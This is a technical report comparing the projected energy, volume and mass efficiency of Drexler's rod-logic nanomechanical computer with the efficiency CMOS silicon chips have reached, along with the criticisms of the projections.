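# Nanomechanical computer projections compared with the efficiency silicon has reached

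## The two kinds of computer and the units for comparing them

A nanomechanical computer has moving parts about the size of large molecules. It would store each bit as the position of a part and compute by letting parts push, block and release one another, like Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century brass calculating engines, but with rods about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) wide. Nobody has built one, but the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described the best-known design, rod logic, in his 1991 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*. He calculated that such a machine would do far more computing per watt, per kilogram and per unit of volume than any chip of the time.

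Those chips have since improved by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Almost all of them use CMOS (complementary metal–oxide–semiconductor), a transistor technology that stores and switches bits as electric charge. Silicon has therefore already delivered some part of the gain that Drexler projected. Working out how much requires care with units, because "one operation" can mean anything from a single rod sliding a nanometre to a multiplication that uses thousands of transistors.

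### How the two gates work

In rod logic, the equivalent of a transistor or simple gate is an interlock, in which two thin rods, each with a small knob, cross at right angles. Hackaday's *Rod Logic and Graphene* (2015) describes the simplest case, an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. A rod that is pushed in represents 1. When the input rod is out (0), its knob is clear of the output rod's path, so a push sends the output rod all the way in (1). When the input rod is in (1), the knobs collide and the output rod stops short (0). The drive mechanism must then pull the output rod back before the next input arrives, so the machine runs on a clock. If two input rods cross one output rod, the output rod can slide in only when neither blocks it, which is the logic function NOR. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) points out that NOR gates alone, or NAND gates alone, suffice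 for any logic function. Pushing a rod against a spring takes work, but most of that work can be recovered on the return stroke, and Drexler's design includes a flywheel to carry energy from one cycle to the next.

A CMOS inverter does the same job with two transistors and a wire. One transistor connects the output wire to the power supply, the other connects it to ground, and the input voltage opens one as it closes the other. When the input is 0, charge flows from the supply onto the wire and raises its voltage to 1. When the input is 1, the charge drains to ground. *Design and Simulation of Reversible Molecular Mechanical Logic Gates and Circuits* (Seet, 2022) likens switching the transistor itself to charging and discharging a capacitor, which takes energy that grows with the transistor's size and with the square of the voltage. The wire also behaves like a capacitor. Each time its voltage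 changes, the circuit turns ½CV² of energy into heat and recovers none of it, where V is the supply voltage and C is the wire's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt.

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) judge that wires now account for most of the switching energy in a chip. Transistors have shrunk, but wire capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre, however fine the wire. At today's supply voltage of roughly 0.7 volts, a wire one micrometre long therefore dissipates about 5 × 10^-17 joules each time it changes state.

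### Energy per operation and the thermal floor

Energy per operation is power divided by the rate of operations. Because a watt is one joule per second, operations per second per watt is the same quantity as operations per joule. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second on 700 watts. That is about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, or 0.7 picojoules (0.7 × 10^-12 joules) per operation.

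Operations per joule leaves out time. A machine that runs at a tenth of the speed on a hundredth of the power does ten times as many operations per joule, but its user waits ten times as long. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, object to efficiency ratings of AI chips for this reason and prefer to multiply energy by delay. This objection matters for any design that saves energy by moving slowly, so a figure in operations per joule should be given with the machine's speed.

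The energy scale starts at kT, the typical energy of the thermal motion of atoms, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, kT is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. The micrometre of wire above uses about 12,000 times that much energy each time it changes state.

The Landauer limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is the least heat a computer must release when it erases one bit. It equals kT ln 2, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2.) Seet derives the limit from entropy, a measure of how many states a system may be in. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, which drops to zero when the bit is reset to 0 and its state becomes certain. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings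 must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat.

In Freitas's simplified description, the register in Drexler's mechanical computer stores a bit as a small ball on one side of a barrier or the other. To clear the register, the mechanism lowers the barrier, which lets the ball wander over both sides. A spring-loaded rod then squeezes the ball into the 0 side. This takes about kT ln 2 of work against the ball's thermal motion, and that work ends up as heat.

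This minimum applies only to erasing information. An inverter erases nothing, since its output reveals its input, but a CMOS inverter still loses all the electric charge on its wire. An AND gate does lose information, because an output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs. If the inputs are random and the circuit keeps no copy of them, the gate loses about 1.2 bits and must dissipate at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle dissipate less than this.

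Conventional transistors cannot get close to the limit, because thermal motion would flip bits at random if the energy barrier were only slightly higher than kT. Seet cites an estimate that switching a standard CMOS transistor takes at least about 100 kT, and the University of Washington's *Where does the energy go?* also gives 100 kT per switching event "at best". 100 kT is about 4 × 10^-19 joules.

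### What counts as an operation

The smallest unit of computing work is a gate operation, which is one logic gate switching once. A processor combines many gate operations to carry out an instruction, which is one step of a program. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers, which have an exponent, as in scientific notation. FP16 and FP4 refer to FLOPs on 16-bit and 4-bit numbers.

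A small multiplier shows how much these units differ. To multiply two 4-bit whole numbers by long multiplication, a circuit uses 16 AND gates to multiply each bit of one number by each bit of the other. It then sums the products with 8 full adders, which add three bits each, and 4 half adders, which add two. Ho and colleagues count 6 transistors for each AND gate, 28 for each full adder and 12 for each half adder, or 368 in all. They reduce the total to 300 because a circuit designed as a whole needs slightly fewer transistors. Only about a tenth of the transistors in a working chip change state in a given clock cycle, so one 4-bit multiplication switches about 30.

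Doubling the width of the numbers quadruples the number of bit products, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times as many transistors as a 4-bit one, or 4,800. Real chips need far more. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second and peaks at 989 trillion FP16 operations per second. That is 148,000 transistors for each operation completed per cycle.

| Operation | Transistors involved | Transistors that switch, at one in ten |
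|---|---|---|
| 4-bit multiplication, bare circuit | 300 | 30 |
| 16-bit multiplication, bare circuit | 4,800 | 480 |
| One FP16 operation, whole H100 | 148,000 | 15,000 |

The last row overstates the circuitry used for the arithmetic, since much of an H100 serves other number formats and other tasks. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of the chip's circuitry works towards FP16, and even a third is ten times the transistors of the bare multiplier. A simple gate has four to six transistors, so a single FP16 operation on the whole chip corresponds to roughly 3,000 gate operations. Treating a projection in gate operations as equal to a chip's rating in FLOPs therefore produces an error of a factor of thousands.

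Freitas gives the speed of Drexler's reference processor as about 10^9 operations per second and adds "~1 gigaflop", a billion FLOPs per second. But that processor has a million interlocks and a clock of about a billion cycles per second, so the "operation" is presumably one step of the whole processor, which is closer to an instruction than to a FLOP. If each interlock's operations are counted separately, the same machine could perform up to 10^15 operations per second.

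Instructions are also an awkward unit, because most of their energy goes to overhead. The processor must fetch the instruction from memory, decode it, find the numbers and store the result. According to a University of Pennsylvania lecture on circuit design, the total energy is about 100 times that of the arithmetic. The overhead also varies between designs. When Intel compared two of its processors on the same manufacturing process and at the same voltage, the Pentium Pro, which used extra circuitry to run faster, spent 1.8 times as much energy per instruction as the older Pentium.

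Energy figures per FLOP can also mislead in two ways. First, chip makers count a multiply-add, the basic step of matrix arithmetic, as two operations, so the energy per multiply-add is twice the energy per FLOP. Second, the energy depends heavily on the width of the numbers. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) lists energies for a 7-nanometre manufacturing process. A 32-bit whole-number multiplication takes 1,480 femtojoules (10^-15 joules), 21 times the 70 femtojoules for an 8-bit one, while for addition the factor is only about 4. In a common 16-bit floating-point format, a multiplication takes 210 femtojoules and an addition 110, an average of 160 per FLOP.

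Ho and colleagues convert between FP16 and FP4 with the square rule, a rule of thumb that gives a factor of 16. The rule applies to the digits of a number and not to its exponent, and the standard 16-bit format has only 11 bits of precision. Lemieux and Overton add that in the narrowest formats, multiplication now takes fewer resources than addition. 4-bit numbers are also much more limited. NVIDIA's version can take only 16 values, all between −6 and 6. Part of the recent growth in advertised FLOPs per joule comes from using narrower numbers rather than from any change in the transistors.

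### Peak and delivered performance

A chip's peak performance is the rate at which it would compute with every arithmetic unit busy in every clock cycle. Delivered performance is the rate it reaches on an actual job, and the two differ mainly because data has to be moved. By Lemieux and Overton's figures, fetching 64 bits from the fast memory beside an AI chip takes 350 picojoules, or about 88 picojoules for one 16-bit number. That is some 400 times the energy needed to multiply the number. A chip gets near its peak only on work that uses each number many times after fetching it, such as multiplying large matrices. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise attributes only a tiny fraction of a processor's energy to the floating-point unit and most of the rest to moving data.

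In an extreme case, Manohararajah and Thangarasa ran a small language model on an NVIDIA B300, a newer data-centre chip, and measured the energy used per token, the word or piece of a word that the model writes in one step. Each token required 3.6 billion multiply-adds, for which they estimated, from a detailed simulation, that a bare arithmetic circuit would need 0.89 millijoules. The B300 used 994 millijoules per token with one user, 1,120 times as much as the simulated circuit, and 347 millijoules with sixteen users sharing the chip, 391 times as much. That is between 7 and 21 billion FLOPs per joule, compared with a peak of 1.4 trillion for even the older H100.

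The two work on a rival chip, and the workload they chose, a small model with few users, suits a B300 badly because the chip uses each weight only a few times after fetching it from memory. They estimate that better-tuned software would close about half of the gap. The B300 should be much more efficient when running large models for many simultaneous users. Still, a shortfall of one or two orders of magnitude between peak and delivered efficiency is large enough to hide many of the differences that a comparison of technologies is meant to find.

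Measured efficiency also depends on how much of the equipment is counted. A chip's power rating covers the chip and usually the memory mounted beside it. A rack of servers adds ordinary processors, network equipment, fans and power supplies, and the building adds cooling and losses in power delivery. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts a multiply-add at 0.1 to 5 picojoules in the logic alone and 10 to 100 picojoules for the whole system, with the building multiplying the total by only a further 1.1 to 1.5. The B300 with sixteen users takes 96 picojoules per multiply-add, near the top of the system range.

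### The units of the comparison

Drexler's power figure covers a single processor and its registers, but not a large memory or the building that would house them. Nobody has run a program on the machine, so its delivered performance is unknown. The fair comparison is with the power a silicon chip alone uses at its peak rate.

This report compares energy use mainly per gate operation, in joules and in multiples of kT, because a mechanical interlock and a CMOS gate do the same logical work. It compares whole processors in instructions per joule where the older projections use that unit. For AI chips, it uses FP16 FLOP per joule, counting a multiply-add as two operations and listing FP4 figures separately. It compares performance relative to size and weight in operations per second per cubic centimetre and per kilogram.

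## The projected figures and how they were calculated

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers, Drexler imagined a brain-like device with nanoscale parts that would fit in a block the size of a coffee mug, run a million times faster than a human brain and draw 15 megawatts. That is a million times the roughly 15 watts a human brain uses, so the device would use about as much energy per operation as a brain does. The 1986 figure is thus a brain's power multiplied by the speedup, and is not based on an estimate of the energy a mechanical gate would lose.

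### The 1989 estimate for one gate

In *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10^-24 joules*, a 1989 post to the internet discussion group sci.nanotech, Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, estimated that Drexler's rod logic would dissipate about 10^-21 joules per "lock" operation, which he called roughly equivalent to a gate operation. The machine would run at 300 kelvin, and each operation would take 50 picoseconds. That energy is about a quarter of kT and a third of the Landauer limit. Merkle noted that any device competing on energy per operation would have to be fully reversible.

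The title of the post refers to a competing device, the parametric quantron, a superconducting switch proposed by the physicist Konstantin Likharev. It would use only 10^-24 joules per operation, a thousand times less than rod logic, but it would work at 4 kelvin and take a nanosecond per operation. Merkle wrote that the difference "largely disappears" if both devices run at the same speed and temperature, and a rough calculation supports this. If the loss in rod logic is proportional to both speed and absolute temperature, running it 20 times slower cuts the loss to 5 × 10^-23 joules, and cooling it from 300 to 4 kelvin cuts it by a further factor of 75, to about 0.7 × 10^-24 joules.

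### The benchmark processor

The design that later writers quote comes from Drexler's 1991 thesis and the textbook that followed, *Nanosystems* (1992). Chapter 12 of the book starts with a single rod and builds up to gates, registers and blocks of logic, then covers the clock, power supply and cooling of a whole processor. Freitas restates the result as follows.

| Property | Benchmark processor |
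|---|---|
| Interlocks | 10^6 |
| Logic rods | 10^5 |
| Registers (one bit each) | 10^4 |
| Size | cube about 400 nanometres wide |
| Mass | about 10^-16 kilograms |
| Clock rate | about 10^9 cycles per second |
| Power | about 60 nanowatts |

A rod in this design switches in about 0.1 nanoseconds, but the processor takes a full nanosecond per cycle because the rods have to move in sequence. Much of the control logic consists of programmable logic arrays, which are grids of crossing rods whose knob positions determine the function. An array needs three successive rod movements to produce its outputs, because each set of rods must settle before the next set can move. Three strokes out and three back take about 0.6 nanoseconds, which leaves 0.4 for the registers. The speed of sound is the upper limit for a mechanical signal, but it is less of a constraint at this size, because at 10^4 metres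 per second, roughly the figure for diamond, a push crosses the 400-nanometre cube in 0.04 nanoseconds.

The size of the parts depends on the error rate the designer will accept. Thermal motion makes every rod jitter, and a large enough jitter could let a knob slip past another that should block it. *Reliability of nanocomputers* (Merkle, 1991) describes the error rate of 10^-12 for rod logic as "simply the design objective" and says the easiest way to lower it is to make the parts twice as big. Stiffness grows in proportion to length, so a part twice the size is twice as stiff and jitters less. The probability of a large jitter falls exponentially with stiffness, so doubling the stiffness alone would reduce an error rate of 10^-12 to around 10^-24.

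That margin may be necessary. If 10^-12 is the chance of an error in one interlock operation, a processor that performs 10^15 of them per second would make about a thousand errors per second. Doubling every dimension would fix this but would also multiply the volume and mass by eight. The benchmark's figures for size and weight may therefore be too low, apart from the objections that physicists have raised to the design.

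### Energy per cycle and per gate

Dividing 60 nanowatts by 10^9 cycles per second gives 6 × 10^-17 joules per cycle, or about 14,500 kT. If the processor completes one instruction per cycle, it performs 1.7 × 10^16 instructions per joule. In his list of projected capabilities, Drexler rounds this to 10^16 instructions per second per watt. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, reproduces that list in a review of atomically precise manufacturing, the proposed technology for building such machines.

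The energy of a gate operation can be calculated from the energy of a cycle in several ways, and the results differ by a factor of almost 50. Freitas gives the loss in the gates alone as about 0.013 × 10^-21 joules per gate per cycle. Dividing the power of the whole processor among its million interlocks gives nearly five times as much, because that total includes the registers' losses. Dividing by the number of rods instead gives a figure ten times higher again, because the processor has ten interlocks for each rod. Rods can be counted as gates because one rod crossed by several others corresponds to one logic gate with several inputs.

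| Basis | Joules per cycle | Multiple of kT |
|---|---|---|
| Whole processor | 6 × 10^-17 | 14,500 |
| Whole processor, per rod | 6 × 10^-22 | 0.14 |
| Whole processor, per interlock | 6 × 10^-23 | 0.014 |
| Gate losses only, per interlock | 1.3 × 10^-23 | 0.003 |

All the figures per rod or per interlock are consistent with the entry in Drexler's list, which gives only an upper limit of 10^-21 joules per gate. The range also helps to explain why Merkle's 1989 estimate is 77 times the 0.013 × 10^-21 joules that Freitas took from the later book. Lengthening the stroke from 0.05 to 0.1 nanoseconds should halve the loss. If Merkle's "lock operation" was the movement of a whole rod, dividing its loss among ten interlocks accounts for another factor of ten. The remaining factor of about four would then come from changes in the design or in the method of calculation.

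The fairest per-interlock figure to compare with a CMOS gate is 6 × 10^-23 joules, because it includes registers, which a processor cannot work without. Even this figure makes rod logic look slightly too efficient by comparison, because the clock drives every rod in every cycle, whether or not its movement affects the result. In a CMOS chip, only about a tenth of the transistors switch in a given cycle, and the energy per switching event covers only those.

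Frank and Knight (1997), in *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers*, estimated that the most efficient commercial CMOS gates then available stored a bit as charge on about 30 femtofarads of capacitance at 1 volt or more. By the ½CV² formula, such a gate loses 1.5 × 10^-14 joules when it switches at 1 volt. That is 250 million times the projected energy per interlock for the whole nanomechanical processor, and over a billion times the projected figure for gate losses alone.

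### Gates and registers

The gates account for only 22 per cent of the benchmark's power. A million interlocks at 0.013 × 10^-21 joules each lose 1.3 × 10^-17 joules per cycle. The other 4.7 × 10^-17 joules must go to the 10,000 registers and any losses in the clock drive and flywheel. Freitas confirms that the total includes register losses but does not list them separately. If the registers account for all of the remainder, each loses 4.7 × 10^-21 joules per cycle, or 1.1 kT.

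A loss of about 1.1 kT per register is plausible. Resetting a register dissipates at least kT ln 2, or about 0.7 kT, and the remaining 0.4 kT would come from friction in the register and losses in the drive. The 1.1 kT figure is only approximate, because the 60-nanowatt total is a round number. A total of 50 or 70 nanowatts would put the loss per register at 0.9 or 1.4 kT.

The gates can lose so much less energy than the registers because they erase nothing. Drexler's logic uses a retractile cascade, an arrangement Freitas describes. The rods move in order, each set responding to the positions of the set before, and every input and intermediate result stays in place until the computation is complete. The machine then copies the answer into an output register and withdraws the rods in reverse order. Each rod retraces its path while the rods that guided it are still in position, so no information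 is erased. Only the output register has to be erased before its next use. This reduces the loss to 0.003 kT, compared with 0.7 kT for a gate that erases a bit at every step.

According to Freitas, a conventional computer erases between 0.1 and 1 bit per gate per cycle, while one built around retractile cascades might erase fewer than 10^-4. If the benchmark processor resets all its registers in every cycle, it erases 10^4 bits for 10^6 gates, or 10^-2 per gate. This places it between a conventional machine and a thoroughly reversible one, because its logic is reversible but each result that enters a register requires an erasure, which dissipates energy.

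The projection also depends on recovering almost all the energy of motion. A rod that slides one nanometre in 0.1 nanoseconds averages 10 metres per second. If the rods make up a third of the machine's mass, each weighs about 3 × 10^-22 kilograms and has a kinetic energy of about 1.5 × 10^-20 joules, or nearly 4 kT. The gate losses come to only 0.03 kT per rod per cycle, so the springs and drive mechanism would have to return more than 99 per cent of the energy they put into a rod. A CMOS gate is not designed to recover the energy of its charge.

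### How the losses depend on speed

*Nanosystems* devotes a chapter to how moving nanoscale parts turn energy into heat, then applies this analysis separately to moving rods, rods blocked by another knob, and registers.

For a rod that is free to slide, an important loss is phonon drag. Phonons are the vibrations that carry heat through a solid. A moving surface meets more of them from the front than from behind, as a cyclist meets more wind, and the resulting drag force is proportional to speed. If the force is γv, where v is the speed and γ is a constant for the sliding surface, then a stroke of length d that takes time t loses

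E = γv × d = γd²/t.

Doubling the time each stroke takes halves the energy per stroke. It also halves the number of strokes per second, so the power falls by a factor of four.

A blocked rod hardly moves, but the drive still pulls on it, stretching the rod and its spring and pressing one knob against another. Most of this energy is elastic and comes back when the drive relaxes. Some is lost because the pressure also confines the rod's thermal jitter to a smaller space, which heats the rod slightly, as compressing a gas heats the gas. If the pull builds slowly, the heat has time to flow out during compression and back in during release, and the machine recovers nearly all the work. A faster pull leaves a temperature difference, and the energy lost per cycle again grows roughly in proportion to speed. The book also covers losses from sound waves that moving parts send into the surrounding structure,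 and from heat flow between stretched and compressed regions of a part. Both losses shrink as the machine slows.

Resetting a register loses at least kT ln 2 of energy, however slowly the barrier and the spring move. Writing a new value need not add to this minimum. To store a 1, an input rod pushes the register's ball against the spring before the barrier rises, and the machine recovers that work when the spring retracts.

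Slower operation could reduce these losses only to a limit. Freitas reports that all the losses Drexler identified in the logic approach zero as the motion slows, but resetting 10,000 registers takes at least 2.9 × 10^-17 joules per cycle, about half of the benchmark's total. The table below assumes that the machine resets every register in every cycle and that all other losses are proportional to speed. Energies are in units of 10^-17 joules per cycle.

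| Clock rate | Gates | Other speed-dependent losses | Erasure | Total | Instructions per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GHz | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 1.7 × 10^16 |
| 100 MHz | 0.13 | 0.18 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.1 × 10^16 |
| 10 MHz | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.4 × 10^16 |

Slowing the clock a hundredfold would therefore only double the number of instructions per joule. To gain more, the processor would have to erase fewer bits. Freitas credits Merkle with suggesting that a nearly reversible machine, running more slowly, could use a hundredth of the energy per instruction, or less. A hundredth of the benchmark's energy is 6 × 10^-19 joules per instruction, enough to erase about 200 bits. With a million gates, that is 2 × 10^-4 erasures per gate, close to Freitas's figure for a retractile computer. The benchmark is therefore much less efficient than a mechanical computer might be in theory,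 though a more efficient version would need a different architecture as well as a slower clock.

Slow operation also saves energy only if the machine loses none while standing still. Transistors leak current even when off, so a chip that runs more slowly leaks more energy per operation. Frank (2003) points out that rod logic should have extremely little leakage, because a knob would have to pass through solid matter to slip out of place.

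### Volume and mass

A cube 400 nanometres wide has a volume of 6.4 × 10^-20 cubic metres. The benchmark performs 10^9 operations per second, counting one step of the whole processor as one operation. This is 1.6 × 10^28 operations per second per cubic metre, or 1.6 × 10^22 per cubic centimetre. Dividing the same speed by its mass of 10^-16 kilograms gives 10^25 operations per second per kilogram.

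The parts fit within the cube. According to Freitas, an interlock with its housing takes up about 16 cubic nanometres and a register about 40. A million interlocks and 10,000 registers therefore fill 1.64 × 10^7 cubic nanometres, about a quarter of the cube's volume, which leaves the rest for the drive system, the flywheel and everything else. The mass is also consistent with the volume. It implies an average density of about 1,600 kilograms per cubic metre, a little under half that of diamond, as expected for a stiff carbon structure with much empty space.

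These figures leave out memory, which could take up much more room than the processor. Freitas estimates that a memory made of register rods would hold about 10^7 bits per cubic micrometre. One megabyte would then occupy 0.8 cubic micrometres, more than 12 times the volume of the processor. Giving every processor a megabyte of this memory would cut the operations per unit of volume by a factor of 13 or 14. Storing the same data on a molecular tape, at about 10^10 bits per cubic micrometre, would add about 1 per cent to the volume, but the processor would have to wind the tape to the right place before reading it.

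Drexler's list of capabilities, as Open Philanthropy reproduces it, also includes "compact" parallel computers that perform 10^15 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10^21 instructions per second, and the cooling of a one-cubic-centimetre system that gives off about 10^5 watts. The two entries are consistent, since 10^5 watts at 10^16 instructions per joule yields 10^21 instructions per second.

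Such a machine would need 10^12 benchmark processors. They would occupy 0.064 cubic centimetres, about 6 per cent of the block, and draw 60 kilowatts, which rounds to the 10^5 watts in the list. If they filled the whole block, they would give off about a million watts per cubic centimetre, ten times what Drexler expected to be able to cool. For a machine of visible size, 10^21 instructions per second per cubic centimetre is therefore the better estimate. The figure of 1.6 × 10^22 applies only to a processor small enough to lose its heat easily.

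### Reuse of the figures in the 1990s

By the end of the decade, other authors were using the benchmark as a standard figure in their own designs. Freitas used it to plan medical robots small enough to travel through the bloodstream. For the robots' power budgets, he rounded it to 10^12 watts per cubic metre, 10^28 instructions per second per cubic metre and 10^4 instructions per second per picowatt (10^-12 watts). He added that computing would often dominate a robot's power needs, so Drexler's figure largely determines how much the robot could do.

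The figure for instructions per picowatt is scaled down from a benchmark processor that draws 60,000 picowatts at full speed. To run on a single picowatt, the processor would have to slow from a billion cycles per second to some tens of thousands. The ratio would hold at that speed only because rod logic should dissipate almost no energy between operations.

Freitas also calculates that a smaller mechanical computer, with 2,000 interlocks and 100 registers, could fit in 36,000 cubic nanometres, a cube 33 nanometres wide. Its complexity would be similar to that of the Intel 4004, the first commercial microprocessor, which had 2,300 transistors when it appeared in 1971. The 36,000 cubic nanometres includes only the interlocks and registers. If the drive system and other parts took up the same share of the space as in the benchmark, the total volume would be about four times as large and the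 cube 52 nanometres wide. Freitas uses the same volumes, 16 cubic nanometres per interlock and 40 per register, for the onboard computer of a molecular assembler, a proposed machine that would build other machines from individual molecules.

In the late 1990s Robert Bradbury scaled the figures up by proposing "Matrioshka brains", nested shells of computers around a star that would use all of its light. The Sun emits about 4 × 10^26 watts, which at Drexler's 10^16 instructions per joule would support about 4 × 10^42 instructions per second. This estimate multiplies Drexler's efficiency by the power available, so any error in his calculation changes the result by the same factor.

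Frank and Knight studied the more general question of how large a reversible computer must be before it outperforms an ordinary one. A computer that erases bits at every step produces heat throughout its volume but can lose it only through its surface, so beyond a certain thickness extra layers do not make it faster. A reversible computer produces less heat per operation, so it can use more layers. From the parameters of several existing and hypothetical technologies, they concluded that a reversible computer based on nanotechnology would need to be only a few micrometres across to outperform any possible irreversible one.

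In the letter that opens *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his first book, Drexler (2006) describes a ten-kilogram factory that could make "a stack of billion-processor laptops" in hours or less. A billion of the benchmark processors would fit inside a grain of sand, not counting memory or cooling. They would draw 60 watts, about as much as an ordinary laptop, and perform 10^18 instructions per second.

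## Tests of the projected figures

A chip's energy rating is measured on working hardware, so it includes every loss, even those no one understands. Drexler's figure for rod logic adds up the losses he identified, so the true figure would be higher if he missed or underestimated any. It could also be lower with a better design, since his benchmark processor was not the most efficient one he could have designed. His figure is therefore useful for comparison only if it is given with an error range.

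Outside reviewers have not supplied that range. Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether anyone could build such machines. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) judges that the book's mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if the machines turn out slower or weaker than it suggests. He finds only a handful of relevant experiments. His review covers the first five chapters, so it omits chapter 7, on energy dissipation, and chapter 12, on computers.

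### Noise in the position of a rod

Thermal motion gives any free object an average kinetic energy of kT/2 in each direction. A logic rod of about 3 × 10^-22 kilograms would therefore drift along its track at a typical 3.7 metres per second, more than a third of its driven speed. During a 0.1-nanosecond stroke it could move almost 0.4 nanometres off position, and an error of 0.7 nanometres is enough to cause a logic failure.

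In Drexler's design, however, the rods never coast freely. Extra knobs limit each rod's travel, and its position matters only at the end of the stroke, when the drive is pressing it against a stop. A rod held this way behaves like a weight on a stiff spring, with a typical jitter of √(kT/K), where K is the stiffness of the contact. A stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a jitter of 0.02 nanometres. Deviations 7.4 times as large, or 0.15 nanometres, have a probability of roughly 10^-12, so a stop of that stiffness leaves a comfortable margin.

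Holding a rod this firmly takes energy. The chance that thermal motion will supply an energy E falls as e^(−E/kT), so an error rate of 10^-12 requires a barrier of about 28 kT. A processor with 10^15 interlock operations per second would need about 52 kT to average one error a year. The projected loss is only a tiny fraction of this energy, so the drive would have to recover nearly all of it, which is possible in principle.

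Quantum effects add little jitter. For the same rod and stop, the quantum uncertainty in position is about 0.001 nanometres, a twentieth of the thermal jitter. A subtler objection is that a mechanism that keeps the rod within a distance Δx and responds B times per second must exert a random force of at least about ħB/2Δx, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For 0.7 nanometres and 10^10 responses per second, the minimum is about 10^-15 newtons. Confining the rod ten times more tightly and responding ten times faster raises it to about 10^-13 newtons, still 10,000 times weaker than drive forces of about a nanonewton.

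Critics in online technical discussions of the design have accepted that such forces would not dislodge the rods, but they infer from them that Drexler's drag figure is too low. Under the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, lower drag on an object means weaker random thermal forces on it. (*Evaluating the friction of rotary joints in molecular machines* (2017) uses this relation in simulations to estimate drag from a bearing's random fluctuations.) Drexler's drag figure is so low that the corresponding thermal forces would be close to the quantum minimum, whereas room-temperature machinery normally operates far above that minimum.

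### Drag at a gigahertz

The same critics estimate that the true losses are 100 to 1,000 times Drexler's figure. They argue that his figure is close to what a flawless block of diamond would lose if squeezed and released at that rate, and that rods that slide and collide should lose much more. They add that nested carbon nanotubes, among the best candidates for a nanoscale bearing, seem to have far more friction than Drexler assumed for his parts.

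*Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* (2022) questions whether the energy lost per stroke grows only in proportion to speed, as in Drexler's drag formula. The kinetic energy that the drive must recover grows with the square of the clock speed, and mechanical systems generally recover a smaller share of it at higher frequencies. The loss per cycle would therefore rise faster than the square of the clock speed. Return springs would probably add friction too. Lighter parts have less kinetic energy to lose, but parts in smaller mechanisms are harder to keep from dragging on one another.

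About half of the benchmark's 6 × 10^-17 joules per cycle goes to erasing registers and does not depend on drag. If higher drag made the other half 100 times larger, the processor would use 3.1 × 10^-15 joules per cycle, about 50 times the published figure. If it made that half 1,000 times larger, the total would be about 500 times the published figure.

In a separate calculation, 100,000 rods making two strokes per cycle would lose 3 × 10^-15 joules if the drive recovered none of their kinetic energy, again about 50 times the benchmark's total.

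A slower clock would offset much of the energy lost to higher drag. If drag were a thousand times higher than projected but still proportional to speed, a processor running at 10 megahertz instead of a gigahertz would use about six times the published energy per cycle and do a hundredth of the work per second.

Defenders of the design answer that some surfaces slide with almost no friction. When the atoms of two stiff surfaces do not line up, the forces on them largely cancel. In a reply to critics, Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* notes that experiments have confirmed this effect, called superlubricity. That makes low drag plausible, but it does not establish how much drag there would be on a knobbed rod that stops and reverses a billion times per second. Physics World's *Friction at the nano-scale* (2005) treated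 friction as an unsolved problem for molecular machines thirteen years after *Nanosystems*, and nobody has since built a rod on which to measure it.

### Bonding and radiation damage

Chemists worried that two knobs pressed together might bond and fail to separate for the next cycle. A bare diamond surface has carbon atoms with unused bonds, and the outer layers of a small crystal can rearrange into graphite. The usual remedy is to cap each unused bond with a hydrogen atom. The Foresight Institute maintains that most hydrogen-capped diamond nanocrystals keep their structure. A reply in *The hard limits of hard nanotech* cites adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice with hydrogen on its surface, which can melt at 270°C and recrystallise without turning into graphite.

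*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that biology already has working girders, bearings and motors of this size. The comparison is weaker for rod logic, because biological machines are soft, work in water and move far more slowly. Adamantane's stability is better evidence, but it is the stability of a molecule at rest, whereas the surfaces in rod logic would strike each other 10^9 times a second. If capped surfaces did stick occasionally, the processor would fail rather than use more energy per operation.

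Radiation also causes failures without changing the energy figure. Background radiation deposits roughly a thousandth of a joule per kilogram per year. A processor of 10^-16 kilograms would absorb an average of 10^-19 joules a year, about a sixth of the energy needed to break one carbon–carbon bond. A single processor should therefore last for years, but a machine with 10^12 of them could suffer up to 5,000 broken bonds per second. It would need spare processors and a way to bypass the damaged ones. Romero, Mauranyapin and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable nanomechanical logic gate*, describe nanomechanical devices as inherently robust to radiation. However, the moving part of their gate has about 30 billion times the volume of an interlock, so it can lose many bonds without failing.

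### What the 60 nanowatts leaves out

The benchmark's 60 nanowatts covers only the processor, not main memory, communication beyond the processor, input and output, error correction or power delivery. The table gives rough estimates of what these would add, as multiples of the benchmark's energy per cycle.

| Omitted item | Assumption | Added energy |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory, idle cells at rest | one 64-bit access per cycle | a few per cent |
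| Main memory, all cells reset | one megabyte, 1.1 kT per bit per cycle | 630 times |
| Communication by rods | 64 bits sent one centimetre per cycle, drag proportional to length | 3 to 4 times |
| Communication or output by chip wire | one bit sent one centimetre per cycle | 8,000 times |
| Error correction | three copies of the processor and a vote | 2 to 3 times |
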